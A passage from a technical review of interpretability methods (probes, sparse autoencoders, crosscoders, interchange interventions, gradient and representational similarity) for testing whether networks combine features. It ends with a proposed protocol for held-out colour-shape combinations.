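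A score on held-out combinations needs a baseline. Suppose a network names the colour correctly in 90% of new images and the shape in 90%. If the two kinds of error are independent, it gets both right in 81% of images. If red squares were the held-out combination, a score of 80% on them would suggest no special difficulty with the new pairing, while 40% would suggest a serious one.

A network can score low on a combination it is able to produce. The image generators in Park and colleagues' experiment could produce small blue circles well before they did so on request. High scores also leave the method unclear, since a network that has seen orange squares may handle red ones only because the two look alike.

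### Linear probes

To train a linear probe, researchers run a model on labelled inputs, record its activations at one layer, and fit a weighted sum that predicts the label. They then test the probe on new inputs. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) used probes to detect whether a sentence was in its language's usual script or in Latin letters. The probes' accuracy rose from near chance in early layers to near perfect in later ones. The later layers therefore contain this information in a form that a weighted sum can recover, but the model may not use it.

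A linear readout can score low on information that is present. Shi and colleagues show that in the one-number code that adds one for red and subtracts one for square, a linear readout explains at most half of either feature's variance, because the other feature causes half of the variation in the stored number. When both features are rare, a readout with a ReLU recovers either one almost perfectly from the same number.

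A probe may score highly even when training contributed nothing to the result. In an experiment from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024), a linear readout recovered a simple feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Researchers therefore need to compare a probe's score on a trained network with its score on an untrained one.

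A score can also reflect another property that correlates with the label. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, mapped the activations of five small language models into a common space. For one of them, Pythia, a question's position seemed to predict whether the model would answer correctly. A question's nearest neighbor had the same outcome 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But Pythia had failed all 24 arithmetic questions and answered 21 of 24 factual ones correctly, so the space only had to separate arithmetic from factual questions to produce a high match rate. Among the factual questions, the match rate was 83%, compared with 77% by chance, too small a difference to mean much with 24 questions. Similarly, a probe for red squares might detect large objects if the red squares in its training images happen to be large.

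### Features active in two domains

A sparse autoencoder learns its own list of features, whereas a probe can only find a property that researchers have named in advance. The autoencoder's encoder turns a model's activations into thousands of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's vector and adds the results to rebuild the activations. Training reduces the rebuilding error while limiting how many features are active or how strong they are. Researchers often then use a language model to label each feature, based on the inputs that activate it most.

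To measure how much two domains share, researchers present the same content in both and list the features active in each. The Jaccard score is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Suppose a photograph activates features for red, square, simple shape, plain background and bright light, and the caption "a red square" activates red, square, simple shape and noun phrase. Three features are on both lists and six are on at least one, so the score is 0.5. For a baseline, researchers compare the photograph with a caption that doesn't match it, such as "a blue circle". If that caption activates blue, circle, simple shape and noun phrase, only one of the eight features is on both lists, and the score is 0.125.

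The Jaccard score doesn't measure how strong each feature is or whether the model uses it. It is also evidence only that features are shared, not that the model recombines them.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used Serbian to separate language from script, because Serbian has both a Latin and a Cyrillic alphabet and text converts exactly from one to the other. Karne gave 300 sentences to the language model Gemma 3 27B and compared the features active at the end of each sentence, averaging over all 62 layers:

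| Texts compared | What differs | Average Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in both alphabets | Script | 0.73 |
| English and an English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English and a Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English and an unrelated Russian sentence | Everything, including meaning | 0.13 |

If each text activates 15 features, a score of 0.39 means two texts share eight or nine of them, and 0.13 means three or four.

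Changing the script therefore mattered less than changing the language. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, seem to have found the opposite. They rewrote text in languages such as Hindi in Latin letters. The units associated with the rewritten text overlapped little with those for the original script (mostly a Jaccard score below 0.3) and hardly at all with those for English (close to zero).

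Verma and colleagues counted only units that respond mainly to particular languages, which leaves out most features that languages share, while Karne counted every active feature. Karne also points out that models rarely encounter text converted to Latin letters in this way, whereas Serbian speakers write in both alphabets. Script has a strong effect on language-specific units, but these results do not show that it outweighs language across all of a model's features.

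Labels can also overstate how widely features are shared across languages. Karne selected features that had labels describing meaning and were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These features were inactive for the Serbian version up to four times as often as for a reworded English sentence. They were also inactive up to 1.35 times as often for Serbian in Cyrillic as for the same text in Latin letters. The fourfold gap is an upper estimate, since Karne chose the features for their response to English and Russian. Even so, a label such as "deception" does not guarantee that a feature detects deception in every language.

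### Large activations and weak features

Sparse autoencoders can also give misleading results because, in many language models, a few activations are so large that one direction accounts for most of the variation. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on ten models with different random seeds and compared the features they found. The dominant direction can be rebuilt from many sets of features, and each run found a different set.

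Features that had no match in a second autoencoder run looked the most important, because removing one of them did the most damage to the model's predictions. In the worst-affected models, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. A researcher who looked for a joint feature among the most important ones could easily pick one that exists in only one autoencoder.

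The usual measure of quality, variance explained, did not reveal the problem. Autoencoders for Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The score stayed high because the variance outside that direction was only about 0.1% of the total. Delisle and Tan solve this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the output afterwards. In affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features with a match in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Many less important features still differed between runs.

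A feature can also be essential to a task while explaining little of the variation in a network's activations. Lampinen and colleagues trained a network to output two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature explained far more of the variation in its last hidden layer. A plot of the two directions with the most variation showed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature.

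Learning order only partly explained why the easy feature caused more of the variation in the network's activations. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still caused more variation. This bias is a particular problem for studies of combination, because "red and square" is harder to compute than either "red" or "square". Reconstructing a feature that causes little variation barely reduces a sparse autoencoder's error, so the autoencoder may miss the joint feature even if the network depends on it.

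### Following features through training

Separate autoencoders for two checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training, produce separate lists of features that are hard to match. A crosscoder fits one list to all the checkpoints. It reads their activations together and computes a single set of feature strengths:

f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b)

Here x_c is the activation vector at checkpoint c, and E_c is that checkpoint's encoder table. The crosscoder then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations with a separate decoder table, D_c:

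x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

Training reduces the total squared error plus a penalty. The penalty is each feature's strength times the length of its vector at each checkpoint, summed over features and checkpoints. If a feature's vector is very short at an early checkpoint and long at a later one, the model probably developed the feature in between. The same method can compare two different models.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to study how language models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. They chose checkpoints where accuracy or the middle-layer activations changed noticeably:

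| Model | Training tokens at the chosen checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM 1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

Each crosscoder had 16,384 features and covered two or three checkpoints. For each feature, the researchers estimated how much removing it would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb at each checkpoint. They then divided the size of each effect by the total across checkpoints. For example, effects of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 at three checkpoints become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the feature matters most at the last one.

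Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. At 1 billion tokens, important features included detectors for the word fragment "-ans" and the word "woman". At later checkpoints, the important features covered whole classes of words, such as plural nouns for people and nouns formed from verbs. New features kept appearing long after accuracy had levelled off.

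Bayazit and colleagues studied BLOOM, a language model trained on many languages. After 6 billion tokens of training, many of its important features worked in only one language, and those that worked across languages mostly detected punctuation. Later, more features worked in several languages, including one for words meaning "boss" in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi. The researchers compared the ten most important features for each language. The overlap among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly at 55 billion tokens but was much higher by 341 billion, although accuracy was similar at both points. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the others, and most of Hindi's overlap came from features for punctuation and brackets.

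The study shows features becoming more general, but it did not test whether the models could use them in combinations absent from training. The importance scores are also approximate. They come from integrated gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to a feature as that feature increases from zero. Because the scores use only the size of each effect, a feature that helps at one checkpoint and harms at another can appear to have the same role at both.

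### Changing a feature to change the answer

Distributed alignment search tests whether altering part of a representation changes the model's answer as predicted. Researchers take two inputs, such as a red circle and a blue square, and predict what the model should answer if only the colour of the first changes. They then search for a small set of directions, called a subspace, that represents colour. The search replaces the red circle's values along those directions with the blue square's and leaves the rest of the representation unchanged. Gradient descent adjusts the directions, but not the model's weights, until the model answers "blue circle".

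For a single direction v of length 1, the altered representation is

base + (v·source − v·base)v

where "base" and "source" are the activations for the red circle and the blue square. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) defines the method's score, interchange intervention accuracy, as the share of cases in which the altered model gives the predicted answer.

An intervention that changes a model's behaviour is stronger evidence than a probe's score. But *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that the altered model can give the predicted answer through a path it does not normally use. Suppose a layer has two activations, and later layers ignore the first. A blue object gives (1, 0) and a red one gives (−1, 0). The second activation is 0 for both, but raising it to 1 would make the model answer "blue". The layer therefore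 plays no part in the model's normal choice of colour.

Now take the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The two objects' values along it differ by √2, so the altered red object is

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second activation is now 1 and the model answers "blue", although neither object produces that value on its own. The diagonal direction combines an activation that differs between the colours but doesn't affect the answer with one that affects the answer but is the same for both colours.

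Makelov and colleagues found a misleading direction in a language model that had to complete a sentence with the right name. The direction seemed to encode the names' positions, but it was in a layer that contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a genuine direction for the same information and confirmed it with further experiments on how the model used it. Researchers can check for a false effect by removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers. If the effect is false, it should disappear.

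A subspace also has to work on new data. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched two versions of a language model for a subspace encoding the carried digit in addition, using 1,024 pairs of problems for training and 64 new pairs for testing. Although each subspace took up more than half of the model's dimensions, replacing its contents produced the predicted answer for only one of the 64 new pairs in one version and eight in the other.

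Giving the search more freedom does not solve this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, a sufficiently flexible nonlinear search can match any algorithm to any network. Its experiments reached almost perfect interchange accuracy even in networks with random weights. The usual restriction to linear subspaces is therefore important, although it could miss a feature stored in another form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that nobody had yet found a nonlinear feature of this causal kind in a large pretrained language model.

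An average score can hide which combinations fail. If swapping colours works for every circle and no square, the average may be 50%. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) links two inputs when replacing the subspace works in both directions, then finds groups of inputs with many links to show where an explanation holds. For combination, the most useful test is to learn the subspace from familiar pairs and apply it to held-out ones.

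### Comparing the gradients of two tasks

Gradient similarity measures whether learning one task would help or disturb another. Researchers compute the gradient of each task's loss with respect to the same weights, multiply the two gradients entry by entry, add the results, and divide by the product of the gradients' magnitudes. With two weights, the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A gradient step on the first task with a small learning rate η would lower the second task's loss by about 24η. With gradients of (3, 4) and (4, −3), the similarity is zero, and the same step would leave the second task's loss almost unchanged.

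Random variation between batches makes small gradient similarities hard to interpret. If the part of a task's gradient that is the same in every batch has a squared length of 1, and each batch adds unrelated noise with a squared length of 9, two batches from the same task have a similarity of only about 0.1. A similarity of 0.1 between two different tasks could then mean that they agree completely. Interpreting the near-zero similarities in the larger OLMo models also requires knowing the similarity between batches from the same task.

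The result of a gradient comparison also applies only to the current weights and to very small updates. Two tasks may have similar gradients because, for example, both require recognising word endings. That would make them easier to learn together, but it would not show that the model can answer a question that depends on both.

### Comparing whole representations

Some studies use representational similarity analysis to compare networks using all of their activations at once. Researchers measure how similar one network's activations are for each pair of inputs, do the same for a second network, and correlate the two lists of similarities. They often treat this correlation as a measure of how many features the networks share.

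*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that the similarity score between two networks also depends on how the features overlap within each network. If both networks compress the same n independent features into m dimensions, with unrelated random arrangements, their score is roughly m/(m + n). Two networks with the same 1,000 features would score about 0.09 at width 100 and 0.33 at width 500. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the wider networks have more features in common, when they only pack the same features less tightly.

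In simulations, two networks that shared only some of their features could score higher than two with identical features that compressed them more. When the features were sparse enough to recover, comparing the features found by sparse autoencoders brought the score close to its maximum. The formula overstates the problem for networks whose training data lead them to arrange features similarly, as Stevinson and colleagues found with cyclic data.

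Measures of individual features can also fail to predict whether a network handles new examples. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 20,000 examples of an artificial task, with either the correct answers or the same answers randomly shuffled. The loss on new examples was 0.0000002 with correct answers and 6.4 with shuffled ones.

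The researchers then used the formula for feature capacity to measure how much of a dimension each feature had. In the last layer of the network with shuffled answers, a few features had substantial capacity and most had almost none, as one might expect if the network had picked out the important features. Capacity was spread more evenly in the successful network. The measure was more informative in the first layer, but it also changed with the scale of the network's output. A network with an orderly set of features therefore still needs to be tested on held-out combinations.

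### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues divide claims about a feature into six levels. Applied to a feature for red squares, they are:

| Level | Claim | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The activations contain some information about red squares | A readout predicts them better than a guess made without the activations |
| Accessibility | A particular kind of readout can recover the feature accurately | A linear probe reaches a standard set in advance |
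| Identification | Researchers have found the feature's actual direction | Independent searches recover the same direction |
| Functional substitution | A reconstruction can replace the activations | The model behaves the same when it runs on the reconstruction |
| Causal deployment | The feature affects behaviour through the proposed path | Altering it changes the answer through that path |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation describes how the model works | It correctly predicts the results of new interventions |

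Evidence for one level in the table does not always establish the levels above it. A probe can read a feature accurately without finding its actual direction. Even a uniquely identified direction may play no part in the computation, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out. The levels describe features and do not measure success on new combinations, so a claim that a model combines A and B also needs evidence from behaviour.

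### A protocol for testing combination

To test whether an image network combines colour and shape, researchers can randomly assign six colours and six shapes to two teams, with three colours and three shapes on each team. The network has to answer "yes" if an object's colour and shape are on the same team. For example, if red and square are both on team 1, the answer for a red square is "yes". Asking the network to name the colour and shape separately would be a poor test, because it could do that without a joint feature.

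To control which colours and shapes appear together, the researchers first hold out 12 of the 36 combinations in three blocks of four. Each block combines one colour from each team with one shape from each team, and no colour or shape belongs to more than one block. One block, for example, combines red and blue with square and circle, where blue and circle are on team 2. The other 24 combinations appear equally often in training, so each colour appears with two shapes from each team, and each shape with two colours from each team. Neither colour nor shape alone then predicts the answer, but the training images contain enough information to work out every team. The researchers also train a second network on all 36 combinations to check that the task is learnable.

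Next, they test the network on the 12 held-out combinations, showing it many images of each and scoring its most common answer. If a network simply gives each colour and shape a value and adds the two, the two "yes" combinations in a block have the same total as the two "no" combinations, as in Lippl and Stachenfeld's task with hidden groups. The network therefore gets at least one of the four wrong in each block, and at most 9 of the 12 right over three blocks. A pass mark of 11, fixed in advance, rules out simple addition, and guessing would reach it only about 0.3% of the time.

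To locate the joint feature, the researchers train a probe for "same team" on the familiar combinations and test it on the held-out ones. They compare its score with that of a probe on an untrained network. After removing any dominant direction, they also train several sparse autoencoders with different seeds and look for features that recur. The network may represent the joint feature as one feature for "same team", or as separate features for "both on team 1" and "both on team 2".

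The researchers then intervene on a subspace that carries the colour's team, which they find using only familiar combinations. For a held-out image of a red square, they replace the subspace's contents with those from an image of another object. The answer should change to "no" if that object is blue, because blue is on team 2, and remain "yes" if it is green, because green is on team 1. Altering the joint feature should also change the answer, while probes can still read red and square. Changes of the same size in random directions should have much less effect, and the subspace should pass the check for false effects.

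Finally, researchers repeat the whole procedure at several network widths, with at least ten seeds and a suitable learning rate for each width. They should report how many runs pass, because an average can hide the fact that some runs succeed completely and others fail completely. If all ten runs fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

When the training data are secret, outsiders cannot control which features appear together or confirm that a combination was absent from the data. They also cannot retrain the model with new seeds, and comparing released models of different sizes is a weak substitute because their data may differ. If the weights are public, researchers can still use probes, autoencoders, interventions and gradients, although an autoencoder trained on other text may miss some features. Following features through training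 also requires saved checkpoints. If only the model's answers are available, outsiders can test only its behaviour.

When researchers can't see a model's training data, they can partly get around the problem by fine-tuning the model on invented facts, which they know are new to it, and testing combinations of those facts. Balesni and colleagues did this with invented couples. This method shows how the model combines newly learned material, but not whether a correct answer about two subjects it learned about earlier came from combining them or from a training document that had already combined them.
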